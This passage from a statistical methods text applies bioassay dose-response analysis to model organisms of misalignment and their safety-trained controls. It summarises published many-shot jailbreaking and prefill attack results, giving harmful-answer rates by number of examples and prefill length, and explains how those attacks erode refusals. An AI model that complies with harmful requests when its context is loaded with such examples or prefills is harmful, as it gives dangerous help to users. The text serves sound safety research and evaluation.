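The first plot shows each model's rate of misbehaviour against the logarithm of the dose, with a separate line for every fine-tuning run. For yes-or-no outcomes, USP recommends a second plot in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% is 0, 1% is about −4.6 and 99% is about 4.6. A logistic curve that climbs from 0 to 100% becomes a straight line in log-odds, and a leftward shift gives a second line parallel to the first. With y misaligned answers out of n, the value to plot is

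ln[(y + 0.5) / (n − y + 0.5)]

The added halves keep the value finite when none or all of the answers are misaligned, but they also make it depend on the sample size. No misaligned answers out of 100 gives −5.3, and none out of 1,000 gives −7.6. The plot is therefore for visual inspection, and the fit should use the counts.

Drawing a separate line for each run also guards against underestimating the slope, because averaging runs with different midpoints flattens the curve. Suppose three runs of the same model each have a slope of 4, a floor of 0 and a plateau of 100%, with midpoints at 250, 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Their average rises from 17% at 250 examples to 83% at 4,000, a 16-fold range of doses, while each run rises from 17% to 83% within a 2.2-fold range. A curve fitted to the averages has a slope of about 1.2. A model whose midpoints vary more between runs would therefore seem to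 respond more gradually, and the experimenter might report a difference in slope that no single run shows.

### Fitting the models together

Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, describe a common habit in the study of perception, where researchers fit each experimental condition separately and then judge by eye whether the estimates differ. They recommend fitting all the data twice, once with the assumption under test and once without it, and keeping everything else the same. The likelihood of a fit is the probability with which it would produce exactly the observed results, and the test statistic is

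−2 × ln(likelihood with the assumption / likelihood without it)

With enough data, and if the assumption is true, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters the assumption removes. If it removes one parameter, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Prins and Kingdom also compare each fit with the raw proportions, which allow a separate rate at each dose. If the four-parameter curve fits much worse than the raw proportions, comparing its parameters between models is pointless.

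For a behaviour that runs from 0 to 100%, USP gives a joint fit that carries over directly:

log-odds = b0 + b1 × log10(dose) + b2 × T

Here T is 1 for the safety-trained organism and 0 for the control, b1 is their common slope, and b2 is the vertical distance between the two lines. Dividing the vertical distance by the slope gives the horizontal distance, so

log10(dose ratio) = b2 / b1

If the floor is above 0 or the plateau is below 100%, the full curve is p = floor + (plateau − floor) / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the right-hand side of the first equation. Zero has no logarithm, so data at zero dose can only help estimate the floor.

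The four models of the difference-in-differences fit into one equation. Let O be 1 for the two organisms and S be 1 for the two safety-trained models. Then

z = b0 + b1 × log10(dose) + a × O + s × S + c × O × S

The specific effect of safety training is 10^(−c/b1), and the leftward shift that remains between the safety-trained organism and the safety-trained control is 10^((a + c)/b1). In the earlier invented example, safety training had a specific effect of 4 on an organism with an original eightfold disadvantage, so the remaining shift is twofold. Estimating the remaining shift this way accounts for how errors in a, c and the slope combine, which four separate fits do not.

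The dose ratio is one estimate divided by another, so its confidence interval needs a special method, Fieller's theorem. The interval becomes unbounded when the data are consistent with a slope of zero, which is correct because a flat curve has no midpoint to shift. For curves with an estimated floor and plateau, USP recommends likelihood profiles or the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many resampled copies of the data.

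### The same shift at three doses

Suppose the safety-trained organism's log-odds of misbehaving are 1 higher than the control's at every dose. If log-odds rise by 2.5 for each tenfold increase in dose, the curves are 1/2.5 = 0.4 apart horizontally on the logarithmic dose axis, a dose ratio of about 2.5. This shift is the same everywhere, but the gap in percentage points varies widely with dose.

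| Control's log-odds | Control | Safety-trained organism | Gap in points | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.67% | 1.80% | 1.1 | about 1,500 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23 | 66 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 99.75% | 0.4 | about 4,000 |

The last column is the number of independent answers that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

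An experimenter who draws 100 answers at each dose will probably detect the difference in the middle row and miss it in the other two, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the organism differs from the control only at moderate doses. A constant shift also makes the gap vanish at the top, so its disappearance there does not mean that the models have become alike. Answers near the midpoint are far more informative about the shift than answers at the ends, but the ends are still needed to estimate the floor and plateau.

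### Percentage points, log-odds and doses

The table also shows that the effect of safety training varies with the dose in percentage points but not in log-odds. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor varies with the level of another, so whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale.

The same problem arises in memory research. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example in which two experimental manipulations have additive effects on memory strength but interact in recall rates, because recall probability is a non-linear function of strength. A claim that people forget faster after less study therefore has no clear meaning until someone justifies the scale. This also applies to a claim that misalignment returns faster in one model than another, measured in percentage points per training step. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements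 and the truth effect* makes the point for yes-or-no judgements like those in a misalignment test, where converting probabilities to an unbounded scale can remove an interaction.

Collecting more data does not show whether an interaction is an artifact of the scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, on whether the effects of genes depend on the environment, shows that any non-linear rescaling of an additive effect will produce a detectable interaction if the sample is large enough. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, some order-preserving transformation can remove an interaction whose lines do not cross, but none can remove one whose lines cross. So if the organism misbehaves less than the control at 100 examples and more at 10,000, the interaction will remain on any order-preserving scale.

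The dose ratio avoids much of the trouble because it compares doses at equal rates. The dose at which a model reaches 20% is the same whether the rate is written as 20% or as log-odds of −1.39. The ratio does depend on how the dose is measured. Counting a prefill in characters instead of tokens multiplies every dose by about the same number, so it barely changes the ratio. But measuring steering by the square of the coefficient instead of the coefficient itself would turn a dose ratio of 2.5 into 6.3, although the same model would still need the smaller dose.

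### Prompts, not generations

The sample sizes in the table assume that the answers are independent. Twenty answers to one question are not, because some questions draw misbehaviour out of a model much more readily than others. USP describes the same difficulty in animal tests, where animals from one litter tend to respond more alike than animals from different litters. With m answers to each question and a correlation r between answers to the same question, the effective number of answers is

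total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The benign fine-tunes in *Position* each answered eight questions 150 times. If r were 0.1, those 1,200 answers would be equivalent to about 75 independent ones, and more answers to the same eight questions could never raise that figure above 80. The low-dose row of the table lists 1,500 as the number needed. More answers make the estimated rates for those eight questions more precise, but the claim is usually about questions of that kind, of which the experimenter has a sample of eight. The unit of inference is therefore the question, or more generally the prompt, and the number of prompts determines how far a result generalises.

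Asking every model the same questions recovers some precision, because a question that provokes one model often provokes the others too. The uncertainty then depends on how much the gap between models varies across questions. A simple way to estimate it is to draw questions at random with replacement, keep every model's answers to each drawn question at every dose, refit all the curves, and repeat a thousand times. With only eight questions, even this procedure is unreliable, and more questions are needed.

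Training runs are a second unit, like plates in a bioassay. Responses measured on the same plate share influences that other plates do not, and USP advises including the plate in the fit. All the answers from one fine-tuned model also share that model's seed. When independent assays are available, USP prefers to calculate the interval from the spread between them. The experimenter averages the logarithms of the runs' dose ratios and uses a t-distribution for the margin of error.

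Suppose three runs give dose ratios of 1.6, 2.5 and 4.0. Their geometric mean is 2.5, but the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 7.9, so we can't exclude a ratio of 1 even though all three runs show a leftward shift. Seven runs with the same mean and spread would give an interval from about 1.7 to 3.8.

### Are the curves parallel?

The traditional check of parallelism adds the term b3 × T × log10(dose) to the joint fit to let the slopes differ, then tests whether b3 is zero. If the result is not significant, the analyst declares the curves parallel.

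Hauck, Capen and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing Parallelism Prior to Determining Relative Potency*, reported that the committee revising the relevant USP chapter had unanimously judged the difference test flawed. This test passes two curves as parallel when their slopes do not differ significantly, so good assays could fail because they were precise, and obviously faulty ones could pass because they were imprecise. In one invented experiment, the slope ratio between organism and control is 1.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.2. In another, it is 1.06, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.10. The test passes the first pair of curves, whose slopes could differ threefold, and fails the second, which is nearly parallel. A non-significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect one.

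Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. USP's *Design and Development of Biological Assays* has the analyst choose a measure of how far the curves are from parallel, such as the ratio of their slopes, set bounds on the acceptable departure, and check whether the measure's whole 90% confidence interval lies within them. The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each bound, so curves whose true departure is outside the bounds have at most a 5% chance of passing. With bounds of 0.67 and 1.50, the second invented experiment passes and the first does not. With this test, more data makes truly similar curves more likely to pass.

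For a four-parameter curve, the plateau and floor need checking as well as the slope. *Implementation of Parallelism Testing for Four-Parameter Logistic Model in Bioassays* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2012) tests the ratios of the plateaus, the floor-to-plateau distances, and the slopes at the midpoint. It avoids the ratio of the floors because floors tend to be close to zero, where a tiny absolute difference becomes an enormous ratio. Most clean controls have the same problem.

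The hard part is choosing the bounds. One method compares the standard with itself. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*, which covers another antibody drug, gave laboratories two coded vials of the same material, measured how much their fitted curves differed, and set the bounds at the 95th percentile of those differences. This allowed a slope ratio of up to 1.38. The equivalent for model comparisons is to fine-tune the clean control several times with different seeds and compare the runs with one another. USP cautions that although this method protects good samples from failing, it doesn't prevent bad ones from passing, and a noisy experiment will produce bounds so wide that nearly everything passes. USP suggests adding cases known to be different, and the untreated organism could be one if its curve has a clearly different shape.

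Another way to set limits on the slope ratio is to work backwards from the result one wants to report, and a proposed revision of USP's *Design and Development of Biological Assays* recommends this method more strongly. If two curves share a floor, plateau and midpoint, but the organism's slope is 1.25 and the control's is 1, the dose ratio is 1 at the midpoint, about 0.76 a fifth of the way up and 1.32 four fifths of the way up. With a slope ratio of 1.5, the dose ratio runs from 0.63 to 1.59 between the same two heights. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method* provisionally accepted slope ratios from 0.67 to 1.50 in its vaccine assay. An experimenter looking for a dose ratio of 1.5 between models would need narrower limits, since unequal slopes alone could produce that ratio.

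Demonstrating equivalence also takes many observations. In simulations of a related test in *Equivalence of dose response curves* (2015), two identical curves with the noisier data passed 12% of the time with groups of 10 observations and 85% of the time with groups of 50. With three seeds per model, most comparisons of model organisms will probably neither establish parallelism nor rule it out. *Parallelism in Neurodegenerative Biomarker Tests* (2025) argues that statistical tests of parallelism on small samples are open to criticism in general.

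A different approach compares the whole curves at once. *Equivalence tests for binary efficacy-toxicity responses* (2019) tests whether the largest vertical gap between two yes-or-no dose-response curves is smaller than a margin, and considers margins of 10 to 20 percentage points reasonable. Margins that wide work badly for rare misbehaviour. An organism whose curve levels off at 8% and a control whose curve levels off at 2% would count as equivalent, even though the organism misbehaves four times as often.

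If the curves pass, the last step is to refit them with one floor, plateau and slope for both models, leaving only the midpoints free. The ratio of the two midpoints is the dose ratio to report. The bevacizumab study calculated its relative potencies this way.

### Equal midpoints, unequal plateaus

When the curves are not parallel, the ratio of midpoints can badly misstate the shift. Take two models with a floor of 0, a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 100 fine-tuning steps. The control's plateau is 30% and the safety-trained organism's is 60%. The ratio of midpoints is 1, which implies no shift. But at 100 steps the control has reached 15% and the organism 30%, and the organism reached 15% after only 33 steps.

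| Misbehaviour rate | Control | Safety-trained organism | Dose ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 steps | 9 steps | 2.2 |
| 15% | 100 steps | 33 steps | 3 |
| 25% | 500 steps | 71 steps | 7 |
| 40% | never | 200 steps | none |

The two curves differ only in plateau, so comparing only the doses at which the models reach 15% misbehavior would wrongly suggest a threefold leftward shift. A higher plateau and a leftward shift cannot be distinguished at low doses. At 10 steps, the control misbehaves 2.7% of the time and the organism 5.5%, while a twofold shift of the control curve, with the plateau still at 30%, would give 5.0%. By 1,000 steps, the organism is at 55%, while the shifted curve would be at 29%.

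This is why USP rules out a ratio of midpoints from separate fits when samples are not similar to the standard. To choose doses for the next experiment, it suggests finding the doses at which test and standard each give the standard's midpoint response, which in this example yields the ratio of 3. That ratio would mislead as a final result because it depends on the chosen response rate, so it is better to report the whole table. *Confidence intervals in general regression models that utilize uncertain prior information* (2020) defines each row's quantity as the difference between the log-doses at which two compounds reach a given response rate, and resampling the questions gives each row its interval. The rates should be fixed in advance, because an experimenter who picks the row afterwards can choose any ratio from 2.2 to 7.

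### Floors above zero

A model that misbehaves 20% of the time without any probe has no dose at which it reaches 15%. A common response is to correct each rate for the zero-dose rate, as Domingues and colleagues do with their misalignment scores. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* applies an algebraically identical formula to mice that sometimes report a flash when there was none, under a theory that treats these false reports as random guesses. Using the formula for a model would mean assuming that misbehaviour at zero dose and misbehaviour due to the probe arise independently, which nobody has established.

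The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose a probe takes an organism from 20% to 36% and a control from 2% to 21.6%. The corrected rate is 20% for both, so by that measure the probe affected them equally. But the control rose slightly more in percentage points (19.6 against 16) and about three times as much in log-odds (2.6 against 0.8). Reports should therefore show the raw rates beside any corrected ones, and a conclusion that holds under only one of the three measures is weak. Setting the floor to zero in the fit to avoid this choice is worse, because one misaligned answer at a dose where the curve predicts almost none is so improbable that the fitting procedure will flatten the whole curve to account for it.

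### A plateau never reached

The same thing happens at the top of the curve. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, consider an observer who detects a faint visual target in six blocks of about 50 trials. At the strongest stimulus, the observer is right on every trial but the last, when a blink leads to a wrong guess. If the fit holds the upper limit of the curve at 100%, that one error cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit lets the upper limit fall slightly below 100%, the estimated slope with the error included is 1.062. Perception researchers call the rate of such errors, which occur however strong the stimulus, the lapse rate. A model that refuses one request in fifty at any dose has the equivalent of a 2% lapse rate.

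Wichmann and Hill limit the lapse rate to at most 6%, which makes sense for an attentive human. A fine-tuned model may level off at 30%, so the experimenter can't assume such a limit and must estimate the plateau from the data. This fails if the data stop too early. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, Prins and Kingdom's fitting software, a free plateau cannot be estimated when few or no trials took place near it, yet researchers very often try. Suppose one curve has a plateau of 30% and a midpoint of 100 steps, and another has a plateau of 60% and a midpoint of 200. The curves give 2.7% and 2.9% at 10 steps, and 5.0% and 5.5% at 20 steps. Data from those doses can't distinguish the two, and the estimated midpoint could be off by a factor of two without any sign of it in the fit.

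The highest rate observed may be below the plateau. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* distinguishes errors at the limit of the curve from errors on the easiest stimuli tested, which may only mean that the stimuli were not easy enough. USP asks for at least one dose on each flat part of the curve, preferably two, and for more doses in total than the curve has parameters, so a four-parameter curve needs at least five. The mouse study found its upper limit with flashes about 16 times brighter than those it used to estimate the threshold. For a language model, 16 times the steering strength or learning steps may destroy coherence before the curve flattens. The experimenter should then leave the midpoint and plateau blank and report the doses needed for the rates the models did reach. The area between curves can also be reported, because it doesn't require a plateau.

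### A model that never responds

Sometimes a model does not reach the stated rate at any dose tested. The organism that He and colleagues safety-trained with PEARL stayed below 2% through 18,000 examples of insecure code, while the presumed clean control reached 26.5%. The dose at which the PEARL organism reaches 15%, if there is one, is above 18,000 examples. Statisticians call such a value censored. Because the control passed 15% within the tested range, the dose ratio at that rate must be below 1, but the data don't set a lower limit for it.

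Leaving out the runs that did not reach the stated rate at any tested dose makes the required dose look too low. Suppose three of five control runs reach the rate at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, and the other two have not reached it by 4,000. The geometric mean of the first three is 1,000, but the median of all five is 2,000, whatever dose the other two would have needed. Recording the highest tested dose as if the model had responded there also understates the dose it needs. Survival analysis, developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, handles such runs correctly, but its standard methods assume that every run would eventually respond. A model whose plateau is below the stated rate never will, and only a curve that has visibly levelled off can show whether a model has reached such a plateau or just needs more examples.

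A milder form of censoring affects every onset dose. On a grid that doubles each time, an organism that first responds at 8 examples has a true onset above 4 and at most 8, and a control that first responds at 16 has a true onset above 8 and at most 16. The reported ratio is 2, but the true ratio could be anywhere between 1 and 4. Published comparisons of onset doses under steering have the same limitation. If the grid is too low for one model, the added doses should be run on all of them. USP notes that repeating only the assays that fell out of range can bias the combined estimate.

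### Curves that fall again

Bioassay analysts say a curve has a hook when the highest concentrations do not give the highest response. USP treats this as a reason not to fit the four-parameter curve, and lists non-monotonic curves, along with contaminated wells, as technical problems that justify excluding data. In language models, the drop in response at high doses is often a real effect of the probe. Pinto's steered model, for example, became incoherent, and the fitted midpoint was beyond the dose at which it collapsed. The experimenter still has to leave those doses out of an S-shaped fit, but which ones they drop can determine the result.

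A rule for excluding doses based on misbehaviour, such as dropping every dose past the peak, makes a rate that is high by chance look like the plateau. A rule based on coherence is safer if it is set in advance and applies to every model. For instance, the experimenter could drop a dose for all models if fewer than 80% of any one model's answers are coherent. If each model had its own cut-off, the one that stays coherent at the highest doses would keep more of them and could appear to have a higher plateau for that reason alone. The excluded doses still belong on the plot, with their coherence rates. The dose at which each model first reaches a stated rate of misbehaviour remains usable, since it does not depend on what happens after the peak.

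Some probes don't give an S-shaped curve even where answers stay coherent. When the dose is the number of examples in the prompt, researchers have fitted a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes and has no midpoint or plateau.

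## Examples in the prompt and prefill length as the dose

Examples in the prompt and prefills change only the text a model reads before it answers, not its weights, so the experimenter can easily give every model the same dose word for word. But both probes work through the tendency of any language model, misaligned or not, to continue in the manner of the text it has read.

### The power law for examples

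In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how Claude 2.0 and four other models answered a harmful request after reading n sample exchanges in which an assistant had complied with such requests. Besides counting harmful answers, they computed the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a fixed harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A lower NLL means a likelier answer. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

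NLL(n) = C × n^(−a) + K

C sets the height of the curve, the exponent a sets how fast it falls as examples are added, and K is the part that remains however many examples are added. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −a on log-log axes.

The rates at which Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to four kinds of request show why they needed the NLL.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
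|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/256, so each cell in the first two rows probably reflects between zero and three harmful answers. Such small counts could hide a difference between two models that is clear in their NLLs. The rates had not levelled off at 205 examples, so no plateau can be estimated. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, however, more than about 128 examples was a saturating dose for all five models, which then gave the harmful answer nearly every time.

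To reduce noise between doses, Anil and colleagues cut the prompts of different lengths from one long list, so the last examples before the request were the same at every length. An experimenter comparing organisms with controls can do this too.

### What safety training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues then measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary dialogues, using insults and deception as the harmful behaviours. C rose during training, while a did not fall and K did not shift significantly. (According to one figure caption, the intercept fell, but the same caption reports a lower probability of harm, which means a higher NLL.) Safety training therefore made harmful answers less likely at any given number of examples, but each further example still made them more likely.

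Training aimed at the probe itself also raised C and hardly changed the exponent. Anil and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned a model on prompts containing one to ten examples, harmful or benign, always followed by a benign final answer. They found it again when they used reinforcement learning to penalise harmful answers to such prompts, starting from a smaller Claude 2.0 model. They tested the fine-tuned model with up to 30 examples, which is only three times the most used in training and far short of the 205 in the table.

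C can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. Reinforcement learning may change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on its preferred words, which would alter the NLL of any fixed answer. Anil and colleagues tested this by recomputing Claude 2.0's curve for insults at six sampling temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. The most favourable temperature, 1.3, lowered the curve slightly, by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so temperature explains little of the rise. But in the targeted reinforcement learning, C also rose for benign answers to benign requests. Anil and colleagues suspect that the model's style had moved away from the fixed benign answers used for scoring. The same drift could account for part of the rise on harmful answers, so the experimenter should score a benign set alongside the harmful one at every dose.

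All these curves come from successive training stages of a single model. There was no separate clean control, and nobody had trained the model to misbehave beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether safety training removes a planted disposition. It is closest to a comparison between a clean control and a safety-trained control, and it suggests that in such a comparison, safety training alone can shift the curve to higher doses without changing its slope.

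### From C to a dose ratio

Suppose two models share a and K, and the second model's C is r times the first's. The first reaches some chosen NLL, L, after n1 examples and the second after n2, so

C × n1^(−a) = L − K and r × C × n2^(−a) = L − K

Setting the left-hand sides equal gives

n2 / n1 = r^(1/a)

If C rises by 20%, the model needs 1.44 times as many examples when a is 0.5, and 2.07 times as many when a is 0.25. The factor is the same for every L, so a single dose ratio describes the whole comparison, and for a safety-trained organism and a control it is

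dose ratio = (C of the control / C of the safety-trained organism)^(1/a)

The difference-in-differences also carries over, with each midpoint dose replaced by the matching C raised to the power 1/a. For example, suppose a = 0.25 and safety training raises C from 100 to 110 in a clean model and from 80 to 96 in an organism. Before safety training, the organism's curve is shifted left 2.4-fold relative to the clean control. The specific effect of safety training is (1.2/1.1)^4, or about 1.4, which leaves a 1.7-fold leftward shift between the safety-trained organism and the safety-trained control.

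Because the formula raises r to the power 1/a, small errors in a flat curve become large errors in the dose ratio. NLLs are summed over every token of an answer, and the axis of the published deception plot runs from 510 to 570. As a hypothetical, suppose one model's curve falls from 550 at one example to 510 at 32, and a second model's curve starts 5% higher. The dose ratio is more than 9 if K is zero, which makes a 0.022, but about 5 if K is 450, which makes a 0.15. Data from 1 to 32 examples may not be enough to determine K, so a dose ratio from a flat curve needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in K.

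A straight line on logarithmic axes has a further ambiguity. With K = 0,

ln NLL = ln C − a × ln n

and raising this line by ln r gives exactly the same line as moving it to the right by (ln r)/a. The model may have become less inclined to give the harmful answer from the start, or it may respond to 144 examples as it used to respond to 100. No measurement on the straight part of the curve can tell these apart.

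The curve has to bend for the two explanations to separate, and it does so at low doses. The plain power law gives an infinite NLL at n = 0, which is impossible for an answer with any probability at all, and its C with K = 0 is really the NLL at one example. Anil and colleagues also fit a bounded version:

NLL(n) = C × (1 + n/n_c)^(−a) + K

Below about n_c examples this curve is nearly flat. Raising C lifts the zero-dose value, while raising n_c delays the fall without changing that value. Once n is far above n_c, the curve depends on C and n_c only through the product C × n_c^a, so with a = 0.5, doubling n_c has the same effect as raising C by 41%. To tell the two apart, the experimenter therefore needs the zero dose and several doses of only a few examples.

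### If the exponent changes

According to Anil and colleagues, a lasting defence would have to lower a or raise K. Suppose training lowers a from 0.5 to 0.4 and leaves C alone, with K = 0. Halving the NLL then takes 5.7 examples instead of 4, and cutting it to a tenth takes 316 instead of 100. Because the dose ratio depends on the chosen level, the experimenter should report it at several levels, as with any curves that are not parallel.

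A lower exponent may have causes other than safety. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, and the model underlying Claude 2.0 also followed power laws on ordinary tests of trivia and common sense. If safety training weakened a model's ability to learn from any examples, its curve for harmful answers would flatten too. The same measurement on a neutral task would show whether this had happened, and whether a control learns from examples as fast as the organism does.

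The power law is open to dispute. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives a rival formula by treating the model as an ideal learner that updates its beliefs with Bayes' theorem.

The simplest learner of this kind compares two hypotheses, that the assistant in the text complies with harmful requests or that it does not, and each example multiplies the odds of compliance by a fixed factor. Suppose each example doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 1,000 for a control and 1 to 100 for an organism. The control reaches even odds after 10 examples and the organism after 6.6. To reach odds of 100 to 1, they need 16.6 and 13.3. The organism always needs 3.3 fewer examples, so the ratio of the control's dose to the organism's shrinks from 1.5 to 1.25 as the target rises. Under the power law, the organism's advantage would be a constant ratio. The experimenter should therefore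 plot the curves against both n and log n before choosing which to report.

### Long harmless text

A prompt with 200 examples differs from one with two in both length and content. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the effects of length and content on Llama and Qwen models, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They put harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless placeholder text before a harmful request. Length mattered more than the number of examples, and on the Llama models harmless exchanges drew out harmful answers at least as often as harmful ones did. Meaningless text was about as effective as harmful exchanges, and sometimes more so.

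This conflicts with part of the earlier work by Anil and colleagues, who found that examples from one unrelated topic did not make Claude 2.0 comply with deceptive requests, though a diverse mixture of other topics did. Kim and colleagues found that topic had little effect. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference, since theirs came from public datasets and the earlier ones came from a model without safety training. The two studies also used different models, so the effect of harmless text has to be measured separately for each set of models compared.

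The effect of harmless text depended on the rest of the prompt. In most of these experiments, the prompt opened with an instruction that encouraged harmful answers. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. The zero dose must therefore contain the same instruction as the other doses. Kim and colleagues also kept only 50 requests, all of which Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o refused when asked directly, so each request accounts for two percentage points. Applied to model organisms, a filter like this would hide differences between models at zero dose.

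For an organism study, the comparison of Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning matters most. The untuned model gave more harmful answers after harmful exchanges but resisted harmless ones well. Tuning made the model more resistant to harmful exchanges and less resistant to harmless ones. A single shift of the curve doesn't explain these opposite changes, although Kim and colleagues measured sampled rates and fitted no exponent. An instruction-tuned organism could therefore show a leftward shift on harmless text relative to an untuned control without having any misaligned disposition.

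The experiment needs a sham dose of harmless exchanges with the same token length as the real examples, and meaningless text of that length is a useful second sham. If the safety-trained organism's misbehaviour rate rises faster than the control's under both real and sham examples, the cause may be that it handles long prompts worse. The experimenter can also fix the total length at, say, 32,000 tokens and vary only the share that shows the misbehaviour, so that the zero dose is all sham text.

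Varying prompt length also produced curves that an S-shaped function cannot fit. Under instructions that encouraged harm, the rate rose at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. An experimenter who tested only up to the first peak would mistake that peak for a plateau.

### Prefill length

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening tokens of harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions and let it continue. They then fine-tuned a copy on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the opening of a harmful answer, to teach it to recover. In these examples the opening was empty half the time and otherwise 1 to 100 tokens long. A judge model scored the continuations, and these are the averages over three runs.

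| Harmful answers after a prefill of | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Without a prefill, the original model's rate was close to zero. A five-token prefill raised it about three quarters of the way to 57%, so the midpoint of the model's dose-response curve is below the smallest dose in the table. A better grid for this probe would start with doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 tokens.

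The two models' log-odds rose by similar amounts between 5 and 40 tokens, 0.60 for the original and 0.49 for the copy, although the second row looks flat. If those slopes continued, the copy would need a prefill more than 100,000 times longer than the original's to reach the same rate. No model could process a prefill that long, so it makes more sense to describe the copy as having a lower plateau within the tested range.

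Even that description rests on doses within the 1 to 100 tokens that the training covered, and results from longer prefills undermine it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, including on models with this kind of recovery training. At 500 tokens, those models refused only about 40% of the time on average. A recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B refused 47 to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the unmodified model refused at most 1.3%. The training had moved the failure to longer prefills, much as safety training moved the curve for examples.

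Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases. This method counts a harmless answer that drifts off topic as a failure to refuse, so their figures can't be combined with those of Qi and colleagues in one curve. It is also the wrong measure for a model organism whose misbehaviour is bad advice, since the model can return to good advice without refusing.

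Averages over models can also mislead. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for prefills of 5 to 25 tokens on five models, before and after a different kind of safety training. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5% at every length, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%. Those prefills were openings that agree to the request, whereas Qi and colleagues used the openings of harmful answers, so prefills of the same length in the two studies are different doses.

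Fewer studies compare against less safety-trained models. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) compares Vicuna-13B, as the safety-trained model, with Wizard-Vicuna-13B, as the one without safety training, over a range of prefill lengths. The safety-trained model did not have a lower rate of harmful answers. However, the two models were fine-tuned separately, so any effect of safety training could be confounded with other differences between them.

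### Continuation or disposition

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(opening) × p(rest, given the opening)

A prefill fixes the opening, so it removes the first factor and measures only the second. Qi and colleagues point out that safety training could in principle reduce the first factor to zero and leave the second at 1, and they found that real training comes close to this. In Llama and Gemma models, the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and pretrained versions differed mainly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. After a long enough prefill, both versions continue the text in much the same way. An organism and a control that share a pretrained ancestor would do the same, unless the bad training changed how they continue.

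A prefill may hide an organism's disposition, because it removes the model's own probability of writing the opening. Suppose a control opens with a misaligned sentence once in 10,000 answers and an organism once in 10, and each continues in the same vein half the time. Without the prefill, their rates are 0.005% and 5%, a thousandfold difference, but with it both are 50%. The experimenter can recover this difference by also computing p(opening) for each model, which needs no sampling.

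Refusals provide the clearest evidence that a prefill can produce behaviour with no disposition behind it. Before any safety training, pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests and pretrained Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues made the models' answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. This isn't evidence of a hidden disposition to refuse, because the models had learned from ordinary text that such an apology is usually followed by a refusal. A model prefilled with the opening of a harmful answer may complete it for the same reason.

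A model's safety training can also remain effective when refusals fall sharply as the prefill gets longer. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. When they inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn again partway through the answer, refusals rose above 95%, even after 500 tokens. The long prefill measured how strongly the preceding text controlled the next words, even though the model could still refuse.

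Short prefills are therefore more useful for comparing an organism with its controls. A grid of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens covers the range where Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose. Once the clean control continues the misaligned opening as often as the untreated organism does, the rate mainly reflects continuation of the prefill, and longer prefills no longer distinguish the models. The sham dose is a neutral opening of the same length. The judge should score only the text the model adds, because the misaligned words in the prefill would otherwise raise the rate by themselves.

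If an organism was safety-trained with PEARL, the recovery training method of He and colleagues, its prefill curve may be low because it practiced with prefills during training. The safety-trained control therefore needs the same practice.

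## Steering strength as the dose

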